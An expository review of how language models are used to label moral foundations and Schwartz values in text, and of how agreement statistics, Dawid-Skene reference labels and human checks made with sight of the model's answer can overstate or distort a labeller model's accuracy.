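# Language models as annotators of values and moral content, and the checks on their labels

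## What value labels are and how agreement on them is measured

A value label records that a text, a reply or a conversation expresses a particular value or moral concern, such as fairness or respect for tradition. Psychologists, political scientists and media researchers use these labels to measure patterns in large bodies of text, such as how often newspapers appeal to loyalty. The people who assign the labels are called raters, and they may be subject experts, trained students or crowd workers. In recent years language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken over much of this labelling. A model that assigns labels is called a labeller model, and the text it labels may come from another model.

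It is hard to tell whether a language model's value labels can be trusted, because raters often disagree about which values a text expresses, and the usual agreement statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

### One sentence, three sets of labels

The post "Not all disabilities are visible!" comes from *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 1,079 Americans rated posts from the social network X. The labels the post receives depend first on the list of values the labeller uses.

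Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Craig Joseph, sorts moral concerns into five foundations, each with a good and a bad pole: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. Each label covers both poles, so condemning cruelty counts as care, just as praising kindness does. A call to stand with the troops expresses loyalty, and a claim that marriage is sacred expresses sanctity. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) found that American liberals drew mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. A labeller that overlooks authority or sanctity would therefore misdescribe conservatives more than liberals. A coder would probably mark the disability post for care and fairness only.

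Shalom Schwartz's theory covers more than morality. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and guide people's lives, and he distinguishes ten of them by the motive behind each. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement) involve openness to change, while security, conformity and tradition involve keeping things as they are. Achievement and power concern one's own interests, benevolence concerns the welfare of people one deals with regularly, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, combines openness to change with self-interest. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

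A later version of the theory has 19 values, and Epstein and colleagues asked their raters to score posts on each from 0 to 6. All the raters of the disability post agreed that it strongly expresses universal concern and does not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about conclusions drawn from a stranger's appearance, and others saw little of that in it.

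The circle also helps to predict which mistakes labeller models make. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 20 models and found that 51% of the wrong labels were neighbours of the correct value, compared with the 24% expected if the models had chosen wrong labels at random. Some confusions went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Labelling demands for equal treatment as kindness in this way would skew any count of values across a corpus towards benevolence.

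The third option is to let the labeller name the value in its own words, without a list. For the disability post, it might return "awareness", "empathy" or "inclusion". Free-form names can capture values that no theorist listed, but somebody must later decide whether "empathy" and "compassion" are one value or two.

### How a model labels a corpus

A researcher defines the categories, writes a prompt asking the model to label each text in a fixed format that a program can read, and adds up the answers over the corpus. Skorski and Landowska (2025) used a simple version of this method in *Beyond Human Judgment*. They told the model to act as an expert in moral psychology, mark each of the five foundations true or false for a single text, and answer in JSON, a format of named fields. For the disability post, the answer might be "true" for care and fairness and "false" for the rest.

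Small choices at this stage change what the labels mean. Skorski and Landowska's format lets a model answer "false" five times, leaving a text with no label. Chetvergov and colleagues listed the ten Schwartz names without definitions and asked for the best three, so the model had to assign values to every text. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses one model to detect which values are present and another to score whether the text endorses each value, discourages it or merely discusses it. Without the second step, an attack on tradition and a defence of it would get the same label. Some answers are also unusable. In one of Chetvergov and colleagues' 21 model runs, the model produced a readable label only 58% of the time.

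Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, ran such a procedure on 12,924 English-language news articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each stated the moral of every article in one sentence, then reduced it to at most three keywords. Because a prompt's wording can affect a model's output, Piper and Pearman randomly chose one of eight versions for each article. They then grouped the keywords, placing *risk*, *privacy* and *trust* under caution, for example, and *growth* and *opportunity* under innovation. Among the AI articles, cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American outlets than elsewhere. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for the more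 negative tone of North American coverage.

Raters checked the keywords for 100 of the articles and found 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. This is a lenient test, since a keyword can be relevant without being the one a reader would have chosen, and it cannot detect morals that both models missed. On the same articles, GPT-4o's odds of producing a cautionary keyword were roughly half of Gemini's, a gap about as wide as the one between Chinese and North American outlets. The regional difference is still credible because it appears in each model's labels separately, but the overall share of "cautionary" stories is much less meaningful because it depends on which model labelled them.

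Researchers accept such doubts partly because human labelling is expensive and slow at scale. Epstein and colleagues paid their raters $15 an hour for about an hour each, some $16,000 in wages, and got 32,370 readings of 5,211 short posts. At five minutes an article, people would need more than 2,100 hours to match the 25,848 model readings in the news study. Privacy is another reason. When conversations are private, as in Anthropic's studies of the values its Claude models express, a labeller model can produce totals without a person reading each exchange.

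### Three tasks that look alike

Suppose someone writes, "I reported my brother to the police for drunk driving." Detecting values in that sentence means noticing that it involves loyalty and authority, and perhaps care for other road users. Judging whether the writer did the right thing is a separate task, and two people who agree on every label may still disagree about it. Inferring what the writer values is a third task, and one sentence provides little evidence for it. In Schwartz's theory, people rank their values by priority, and a person's ranking shows only over many choices in which values conflict.

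Chetvergov and colleagues state that their labels identify the value a situation expresses, not the model's own preference or moral acceptability. Other work uses labels to infer what people value. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier project that labelled 11.4 million Reddit comments to build value profiles of 19,000 users. These profiles are accurate only if people express values roughly in proportion to how strongly they hold them. Someone may argue about security often because they use a forum about it, even if they don't value it highly.

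Epstein and colleagues found that, for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether the rater saw it in a post.

### Majority labels, soft labels and the reference

To score a labeller model, a researcher needs a reference label, the one that counts as correct. Suppose two of five raters see humility in the disability post. The majority label is "no humility", which leaves out the minority view. Some research on moral foundations accepts a label if any rater gives it, which would make the reference label "yes". A soft label records the split as 40% yes and 60% no. A model that answers with an unqualified "yes" is wrong under the majority label, right under the any-rater rule, and overconfident under the soft label.

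Skorski and Landowska estimate the reference labels with a statistical model that accounts for each rater's reliability. Reference labels can also come from language models. Chetvergov and colleagues considered a text for their test set only if two models agreed on its value, which happened for about a third of the 43,165 texts given to both. Two people then labelled each of the 1,000 texts in the final set. Both confirmed the models' choice on 61% of the texts, and at least one did on 95%. The test set therefore over-represents texts that are easy for models to agree on, so accuracy on ordinary text could well be lower.

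### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The plainest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label; call it P. Its weakness is that two people who say "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they never read the texts. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Multiply the two raters' rates of saying "yes", do the same for "no", and add the products. The sum, E, is the agreement to expect from two raters who keep those rates but label at random. Then

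κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an example in which two sets of labels match on 86 of 94 items, so the observed agreement, P, is 0.915. Both categories are fairly common, the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.572, and kappa is 0.80.

Now take a rare value. Two raters label 100 texts with these results:

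| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater A: no | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 texts, so P is 0.92, almost the same as before. But each labels 94% of the texts "no", so E is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

Researchers who find that result too harsh often report PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It replaces E with the chance agreement expected if all labels were equally common. For two labels it is 2P − 1, here 0.84; for k labels it is (kP − 1) / (k − 1). On the scale that many studies borrow from the statisticians Landis and Koch, the same hundred texts show "fair" agreement at 0.29 and "almost perfect" agreement at 0.84.

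Two more statistics extend the idea to larger groups. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters by averaging agreement over pairs and computing E from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that the pooled label frequencies would produce. It can be computed when ratings are missing, and on a numerical scale it can count 5 against 6 as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 6. In the example both statistics come to about 0.29, so neither removes the problem of rare labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show the effect in real coding tasks. Their three human coders agreed on 88% of labels for fiscal policy and 90% for commercial issues, yet alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.37 for commercial issues, where few texts were positive.

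One option for rare values is to drop kappa. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that models give to Indian users, did this when checking translations, because its validators approved nearly all of them and kappa can be very low in that situation. Kappa can also change a lot when a single label changes. If one rater in the example changes one "no" to match the other's "yes", kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.42.

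PABAK has a worse defect for anyone who studies a rare value, because it can be high even when annotators never agree on which items express that value. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error* gives an example in which two radiologists each mark five of 200 X-rays as abnormal and never pick the same one. They agree on 95% of the images, which gives a PABAK of 0.90, while kappa is slightly below zero. Value labels can have a similar problem. For sanctity in Reddit comments, Skorski and Landowska report a PABAK of 0.83 among trained coders, but estimate that the average coder missed 55% of the comments that expressed it.

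Percent agreement cannot be compared across label sets either. The two people who checked each of Chetvergov and colleagues' texts chose the same value only 62% of the time, but kappa was 0.58. This is twice the kappa in the rare-value example because two people rarely match by chance when there are ten roughly balanced categories.

It is sensible to report several agreement statistics along with the raw counts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, gives percent agreement, kappa, PABAK and alpha. In the worked example, the most informative counts are the ten texts marked by at least one rater, of which only two were marked by both.

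Even a complete set of such figures cannot show that the shared label is right, and an average can hide whose reading was outvoted. Four questions therefore apply to any labeller model. Does it agree with raters about as well as they agree with each other, including on the texts where the value is present? Do its labels preserve minority readings, such as that of the people who saw humility in the disability post, or does one model's reading replace them all (homogenization)? When raters split 60 to 40, does the model's uncertainty match the split (calibration to disagreement)? Are its labels then used to train or judge other models that share its errors, so that agreement between them no longer tests whether either is correct (circularity)?

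## Moral foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news

Skorski and Landowska compared three language models with nearly 700 people who had labelled moral foundations in more than 100,000 texts, and concluded that the models did this better than most of the people. The same two researchers had reported almost the opposite a month earlier in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), where every model they tested missed most of the loyalty and sanctity that people had marked in tweets and Reddit comments. Both studies used these two corpora and Claude Sonnet 4, and they differed most in how they decided which labels were correct.

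### The corpora and the prompt

The human labels came from three existing corpora:

| Corpus | Texts | Human labels | Annotators | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus) | 33,686 | 128,454 | 23, trained | 3.8 |
| Reddit comments (Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus) | 17,885 | 61,226 | 6, trained | 3.4 |
| News segments (extended Moral Foundations Dictionary) | 54,867 | 73,001 | 654 crowd workers | 1.3 |

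The tweets cover seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. The Reddit comments come from forums on American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The news segments come from about 8,000 documents by outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), which models each tweet annotator separately, shows that a few of the 23 annotators labeled most of the corpus. In the news corpus, at least two-thirds of the segments each had only one human annotator.

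Skorski and Landowska gave the same texts to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Their true-or-false prompt contained no definitions, no examples and no option to mark a text as a close call. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. The three models refused less than 1% of the texts, but in a side experiment Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets for abusive or sexual language. Refusing such posts would leave labels missing where people are angriest.

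### How the Dawid-Skene model estimates the truth

Skorski and Landowska estimated their reference labels with a version of a statistical model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The model estimates the true labels and each annotator's reliability together.

The method starts from an assumption: every text has one true label for each foundation, yes or no, which nobody observes. Each annotator then has a confusion matrix, a small table of how often that person answers yes or no when the truth is yes, and how often when the truth is no. For sanctity in Reddit comments, Skorski and Landowska's estimates for the average coder were:

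| | Coder answers yes | Coder answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity present | 44.6% | 55.4% |
| Sanctity absent | 3.7% | 96.3% |

Someone who knew these matrices, and knew how common sanctity is, could work out the probability of each true label with Bayes' rule:

P(truth is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

π(k) is the share of all texts whose true label is k. θ₁(k, y₁) is the rate at which annotator 1 gives the label y₁ to texts whose true label is k, and each annotator who read the text has one such term. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the product for yes and for no, then divides each by their sum.

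If 5% of comments express sanctity, and one of three average coders answers yes for a comment while the other two answer no, the product for sanctity being present is 0.05 × 0.446 × 0.554 × 0.554, or 0.0068. The product for it being absent is 0.95 × 0.037 × 0.963 × 0.963, or 0.0326. The probability that the comment expresses sanctity is therefore 0.0068 / (0.0068 + 0.0326), about 17%. If two coders had answered yes and one no, it would be 81%. With real annotators, the result also depends on which of them answered yes, because a yes from someone who rarely raises false alarms is stronger evidence than one from someone who often does.

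In practice nobody knows the matrices either, so a computer searches for the combination of prevalence and matrices that best explains all the observed labels. Skorski and Landowska started the search from a weak belief that annotators are right more often than wrong. For a yes/no question, they expected 80% of answers to be correct and gave this belief about as much weight as two or three observed labels. Some such belief is necessary because the labels would fit equally well if "yes" and "no" were swapped throughout.

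To evaluate a language model, they added it to the panel as another annotator, reran the whole estimation, and took the model's confusion matrix from the results. They did this separately for each model and corpus.

### What they found

The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of texts with a foundation that the labeller marks, and the share of texts without it that the labeller leaves unmarked. Random guessing gives 50%. On Reddit, Claude scored between 80% and 91% depending on the foundation, and the average annotator scored between 69% and 76%. Three models, three corpora and five foundations give 45 comparisons between a model and the annotators, and in 38 of them the model scored at or above the annotators' 75th percentile.

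Most of the advantage came from finding cases that people left unmarked. On average the models missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a foundation, and people missed 52.7%. The models raised more false alarms, 16.1% against 10.1%. Skorski and Landowska call this a slight increase, but the overall average hides a large difference between corpora. Averaging their figures within each corpus gives:

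| Corpus | Missed by models | Missed by people | False alarms, models | False alarms, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 15% | 50% | 17% | 6% |
| Tweets | 18% | 51% | 19% | 8% |
| News segments | 23% | 58% | 13% | 15% |

The models raised two to three times as many false alarms as trained annotators. The model and human averages are close only because of the crowd workers, who did poorly on both measures. In the most extreme case, Claude wrongly labeled 35.8% of the tweets that did not express care as expressing it, compared with 6.9% for the average annotator.

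Some models did no better than a typical person. Skorski and Landowska ran GPT-5 mini only on the news segments, where it ranked at the 46th percentile for authority, the 45th for loyalty and the 49th for sanctity. The average crowd worker's balanced accuracy on those segments was 62% to 64%, so a middle rank is a weak result. DeepSeek and Llama were both at the 43rd percentile for fairness in Reddit comments.

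The Reddit percentiles are less precise than they look, because each ranks one model against six coders. The 43rd percentile, for example, means fifth place out of seven. DeepSeek and Llama came last at judging whether a comment had any moral content. Both reached the 100th percentile on that question in the news corpus, but the crowd workers there had recorded only positive labels, and Skorski and Landowska warn that the category is unreliable.

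### Do the models really beat people?

The claim depends on the estimated truth, which the model under test helped to produce. The comment that one of three coders marked for sanctity had a 17% chance of expressing it. Suppose Claude joins the panel with the error rates that Skorski and Landowska estimated for it on Reddit sanctity, a false negative rate of 7.9% and a false positive rate of 9.5%. A yes from Claude would raise the probability to 67% and a no would lower it to 2%, so Claude's answer would decide the label it is scored against.

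The human annotators benefit in the same way, since the panel includes their labels too. But the benefit grows with an annotator's estimated reliability, and the language model also has the advantage of having labeled every text, while the average Reddit coder labeled a little over half of them.

The problem is worst in the news corpus, where at least two-thirds of the segments were labelled by only one crowd worker and one language model. Two yes/no labellers produce only three independent frequencies (how often both say yes, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does), but the Dawid-Skene model has to estimate five numbers: the prevalence and two error rates for each labeller. It is therefore impossible to tell from these segments alone which of the two is wrong. The estimates have to rely on the segments with more labellers and on prior assumptions about accuracy.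 Estimating the true labels from people alone, then grading the language model against them, would be a cleaner test.

A second difficulty is that multiplying the annotators' rates is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label, so that one coder missing sanctity in a comment doesn't make the next coder more likely to miss it. That is hard to believe for ironic or allusive comments, or for six coders who trained on the same manual. The direction of the resulting error is unclear. A model that notices subtle cases all the coders missed will appear to produce false positives. But if the coders and the model all respond to the same loaded words, their shared mistakes will be treated as correct, and all of them will look more accurate than they are.

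*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) reports that, in subjective labelling tasks, a model's labels were less correlated with a person's than two people's labels were with each other, after accounting for a second answer from the same model. People evidently share something in how they read these texts that the models do not reproduce. This may be insight or a common blind spot, and the Dawid-Skene formula cannot distinguish between them.

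Skorski and Landowska at least avoided a more serious version of the problem by never putting two language models on the same panel. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for panels of language models because the models share training text and alignment procedures. It gives a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a benchmark that combines several models' labels, cites a result by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can change which label is most probable.

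The only check from outside the panel was a review by one independent expert. Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which the models had found substantially more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. This is evidence that people overlook moral content, but the sample could not show what the models missed because it included no posts that people marked and the models did not. The review also relies on one expert's opinion in a field where trained coders often disagree.

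The published examples of moral language "missed by humans" are also less clear-cut than that phrase suggests. In one, a commenter calls it "immoral and extremely disrespectful" that a therapist told a friend about the friend's husband, who seems to have been the therapist's patient. According to Skorski and Landowska, no annotator detected moral language, while Claude marked all five foundations, including sanctity on the grounds that the comment treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred.

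Care and loyalty are reasonable labels for a breach of confidence, but sanctity is hard to justify. The way labels were counted may also explain why the annotators appear to have found no foundation in the comment. The Reddit coders could choose "thin morality", a label for moral judgements that belong to no particular foundation, and Skórski and Landowska counted it as no foundation in their earlier study. If they did so again, a coder who recognised the comment as a moral judgement could still appear to have missed it.

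### How the reference rule changes the verdict

Other researchers have used the simpler any-rater and majority rules. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which introduced a set of classifiers for the five foundations, follows the any-rater rule, and so does *The Moral Gap*. For the comment that one coder in three marked for sanctity, the rules grade the same answer from Claude differently:

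| | Any-rater rule | Majority rule | Dawid-Skene, with Claude on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers yes | correct | false alarm | probably correct (67%) |
| Claude answers no | miss | correct | almost certainly correct (98%) |

Over a whole corpus, the method of combining raters' labels can greatly change a model's measured error rates. When Skórski and Landowska used the any-rater rule, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity, with a false alarm rate of 6.4%. When they used Dawid-Skene, it missed 7.9%, with a false alarm rate of 9.5%.

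A rough calculation shows how one labeller can receive both scores. If three coders with the average error rates above each label 1,000 comments, 50 of which express sanctity, at least one coder will mark about 41 of the 50. At least one will also mark about 102 of the other 950, because the three small false alarm rates add up. The any-rater reference then has 143 positives. Claude, with its Dawid-Skene error rates, would mark 38 of the 41 and 10 of the 102, so it would appear to miss 95 of the 143, or 66%. That is close to the reported figure, although the 5% prevalence is an assumption and real coders' error rates vary.

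Whether Claude is a good detector of sanctity therefore depends on how those 102 comments are labeled. Dawid-Skene treats a lone yes from an average coder as probably a mistake, while the any-rater rule assumes that the coder noticed something the others missed. The second view may be right for values that only some readers notice, such as sanctity when most coders are secular. No statistic computed from the labels can show which view is correct.

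The rule also affects comparisons between models. *The Moral Gap* concluded that language models were inferior to DeBERTa, a smaller model that Skórski and Landowska trained on labelled examples. On Reddit sanctity, DeBERTa had an F1 score of 0.44 and Claude 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of a labeller's positives that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. But DeBERTa had trained on four-fifths of the same corpus, so it could learn how readily at least one of that corpus's annotators would mark a foundation as present. When it was trained on one corpus and tested on the other, its lead over Claude on Reddit care almost disappeared, and Claude did better on Reddit loyalty and on fairness in tweets.

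Claude's threshold for applying a label depended on the prompt. After Skórski and Landowska added instructions that encouraged more labels, its miss rate for sanctity in Reddit comments fell from 69.5% to 60.5%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 6.4% to 11.6%.

A model that seems to miss moral content under the any-rater rule would seem to over-label it under the majority rule. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and several other models on the Reddit corpus. They counted a foundation as present if at least half of the annotators had marked it, the same threshold as in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022). They also removed comments that some annotators had called moral and others non-moral, along with the whole French politics section, where agreement was low. GPT-4 found 70% of the positives, but only 48% of the positives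 it reported were correct.

Bulla and colleagues took more care than Skorski and Landowska to avoid scoring labellers against their own labels. They left out each annotator in turn, took the majority label of the others, and scored both that annotator and the models against it. On comments about everyday life, GPT-4 reached a weighted F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the average annotator. The best annotators still scored slightly higher, at 0.71 against 0.69.

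Their explanation for the result is persuasive. The reference is an average of several people's judgements, and GPT-4's labels may be closer to that average than one person's are. An annotator scores lower for any unusual reading, whether careless or perceptive. If so, "better than the average human" means more typical than the average human, which is useful for some purposes but is different from detecting more of the moral content in a text.

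*EMONA* (Lei, Miah and colleagues, 2024), an older study, compared labellers in pairs rather than against reference labels. Five annotators and GPT-4 decided which of 3,194 events in 25 news articles carried a moral judgement. The annotators' average kappa with each other was 0.53, and GPT-4's average kappa with them was 0.47. The gap was wider, 0.72 against 0.55, when they chose among ten moral categories (the good and bad pole of each foundation). The annotators had gone through rounds of training and discussion together. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so these results may not hold for current models.

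The EMONA figures are still useful for judging how being on the panel affects an annotator's measured agreement. When Lei and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority label, which included that annotator's own vote, average kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.70 on the first task and from 0.72 to 0.87 on the second. Some of the rise is legitimate, because a majority is less erratic than an individual, and the rest comes from annotators agreeing with their own votes.

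### A better labeller can give a worse total

Suppose that Skorski and Landowska's error rates are exactly right. It still does not follow that a researcher who wants to know how common sanctity is should prefer Claude to a person. Take 1,000 Reddit comments again, with a true prevalence of 5%:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average coder |
|---|---|---|
| True cases marked, out of 50 | 46 | 22 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 90 | 35 |
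| Reported prevalence | 13.6% | 5.7% |
| Share of positives that are correct | 34% | 39% |

Claude has a balanced accuracy of 91% but labels nearly three times as many comments positive as it should, while the average coder, at 70%, gets the total almost exactly right. Claude wrongly labels 9.5% of the 950 negative comments as positive, or about 90, and correctly labels 92.1% of the 50 positive ones, or about 46, so only about one in three of its positive labels is correct. To get the total right, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.4%.

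Balanced accuracy hides this because it gives the 50 positive comments the same total weight as the 950 negative ones. The coder has the higher plain accuracy, 94% to 91%, but a labeller that always answered no would score 95%.

The coder's total is accurate only by luck, however, because the 28 missed cases and 35 false alarms nearly cancel out. If the true prevalence were 20%, the coder would report 11.9% and Claude 26.0%, so Claude would be closer. Claude's labels also reflect changes in prevalence better. If sanctity rose from 5% to 10%, Claude's figure would rise by 4.1 percentage points and the coder's by only 2.0. Claude's labels could therefore work well for comparing two forums, provided that its error rates are the same in both, even though neither forum's total would be reliable.

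*Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about the research published by Landowska's own university, Kozminski, conveys none of this. It describes a false alarm as excessive sensitivity at worst, and a missed case as the truly risky error. Preferring false alarms to missed cases is reasonable in a moderation system where a person reviews each flagged post, although that person would have to discard two out of three flags. The preference is wrong for counting, because nobody checks the individual labels and the false alarms are included in the result.

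Researchers can correct a total if they know the labeller's error rates, as some political scientists do. Here they would first have to choose between two figures for the share of sanctity content that Claude misses, 7.9% and 69.5%.

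## Human checks made with and without sight of the model's label

The two figures for how much sanctity content Claude misses, 7.9% and 69.5%, both come from comparing its labels with those of people who had not seen Claude's. Many researchers use a quicker check, in which they show a person the text with the model's label and ask whether the label is right. Piper and Pearman's raters checked the keywords for news articles this way. Papers tend to report the results of both methods as "accuracy" or "human validation", even though a person may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

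### Nine people confirm GPT-4o's answers

Islam and Goldwasser (2025), in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, used GPT-4o to label tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Their list of moral foundations includes a sixth, liberty and oppression, which opponents of vaccination often invoked. For each tweet, the model named one foundation or "none", identified who was acting well or badly and who gained or suffered, and explained its choices. It labeled a tweet that called Biden's vaccine mandate tyranny as oppression, with Biden as the negative actor and "we" as the negative target.

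Nine unpaid volunteers from the researchers' academic networks then checked 150 tweets. Each screen showed the tweet, GPT-4o's answer and its explanation, and the volunteers marked whether the answer was correct. Those who ticked "yes" could move on, but those who ticked "no" had to choose another foundation and highlight the people or groups involved. By majority vote, the volunteers judged the foundation correct in 92.67% of cases and the whole answer correct in 90.79%. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.979.

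That is a very high level of agreement for moral labels. Lei and colleagues' trained annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.72 on moral categories. The vaccine tweets were not all clear-cut, either. One compared "the gene jab" to petrol on a fire, and GPT-4o labelled it as sanctity. One volunteer agreed, another chose care, and a third saw no moral content. Islam and Goldwasser settled such cases by discussion, and they do not say whether they computed alpha before or after it. The more likely reason for the high figure is that everyone started from the same suggested label and could accept it with one click. Volunteers who accepted it would agree with each other even if they would have chosen different labels on their own.

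When the volunteers judged answers without seeing explanations, measured accuracy fell by 26 points to 64.81%. Islam and Goldwasser treat the difference as evidence in favour of explanations. But if GPT-4o's answers were the same both times, their correctness cannot have changed, and the gap shows how far the explanations persuaded people. Some of that persuasion may have been justified, since an explanation can point out a reading that a hurried person missed.

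GPT-4o's answers may also have differed between the two rounds. The results table describes the lower figure as coming from a prompt without explanations, which could have made GPT-4o less accurate. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tweets out of 150, so the two rounds may not have covered the same tweets. The volunteers did not label the tweets from scratch, so we cannot tell how often they would have reached GPT-4o's answer on their own.

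### Twelve people label without seeing the answer

Chetvergov and colleagues had twelve people label 1,000 Russian texts, with two people labelling each text. They did not see the reference label that two models had agreed on. (A reference made by models has its own problems.) Using a guide to the definitions, they chose the most prominent of the ten Schwartz values in each text.

| Measure | Result |
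|---|---|
| Texts where at least one person chose the reference label | 95.0% |
| Texts where both people did | 61.1% |
| Single judgments that matched the reference label | 78.1% (kappa 0.756) |
| Texts where the two people chose the same value | 62.4% (kappa 0.582) |

The 95.0% is the most impressive of these figures but the least informative, because it counts a text as passing if either person backs the label. If each person independently chose the reference label 78.1% of the time, at least one would choose it in 95.2% of cases (1 − 0.219 × 0.219), and both would in 61.0% (0.781 × 0.781). Chetvergov and colleagues observed almost exactly these rates. The jump from 78% to 95% therefore comes from the counting rule.

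The rule flatters weak labels most:

| Each person's agreement with the label | At least one of two agrees | Both agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a random choice among ten values) | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 78.1% | 95.2% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

Accepting a label when at least one checker agrees becomes even more lenient as checkers are added. If five checkers each independently agreed half the time, 97% of labels would have at least one supporter.

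Both people chose the reference label on 611 texts, exactly one did on 339, and neither did on 50. The two people matched each other on 624 texts, so they agreed on a different value on only 13, which is good evidence for the models' labels. But on the 339 split texts, two people with the same guide chose different values, and the "at least one" rule counts all of these as successes.

People also agreed with the reference label more often than with each other, 78.1% against 62.4%. They did not see the models' answers, so those answers cannot have swayed them. Probably the reference label is usually the most common reading, and individuals depart from it in different ways, as Bulla and colleagues suggested of GPT-4's moral labels. The test set's bias towards texts that models easily agree on also contributed to the gap, and this bias is stronger for some values than for others. The models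 agreed on 58% of the candidate texts for power but only 19% of those for stimulation, so the stimulation texts in the test were filtered especially heavily.

A weakness of the blind check was that people could not answer "none". GPT-4.1-mini, one of the two models behind the reference labels, had that option and used it on between 12% and 31% of the candidate texts, depending on the value. A person who saw no value in a text still had to pick one, so the 78.1% measures how often people chose the same value as the models, but not how often they saw any value in the text.

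The difference between the 78.1% and the vaccination study's 92.67% does not measure the effect of seeing the model's label, because the studies also differ in language, in the list of values and in how they chose texts. Measuring that effect takes an experiment in which people label the same texts with and without a suggestion.

### What a suggestion does to people's labels

People who see the model's label before choosing their own are likely to anchor on it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974 as the tendency for a judgment to stay close to the first answer a person meets. Someone who sees a suggested label only has to decide whether it is defensible, whereas someone with a blank form has to search a list for the best one. Many suggestions are defensible when a text could reasonably carry several labels.

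Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared human labelling with and without sight of a model's suggestions in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. Most of them labelled quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19, using 20 themes such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family. Labelling these themes takes interpretation similar to labelling values, though the themes are not themselves values. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as a list of tags marked "from AI", or as answers already highlighted on the form.

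| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 people also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority label | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list of tags) |

GPT-4's labels were identical in both columns, and only the people's labels changed. A researcher who used the assisted labels as the reference would have rated the model much higher. They would also have rated the people as more reliable, since unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the answers were already highlighted. An alpha of 0.979 among people who all saw the same suggestion is therefore weak evidence that they would agree unaided.

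The suggestions would also have led an analyst to a different conclusion about why these New Yorkers got vaccinated. Majorities of people working without GPT-4's tags found only 4 quotes in which a speaker mentioned basing health decisions on data. Among people who saw the tags, the number was 19, the same as for quotes about wanting life to get back to normal.

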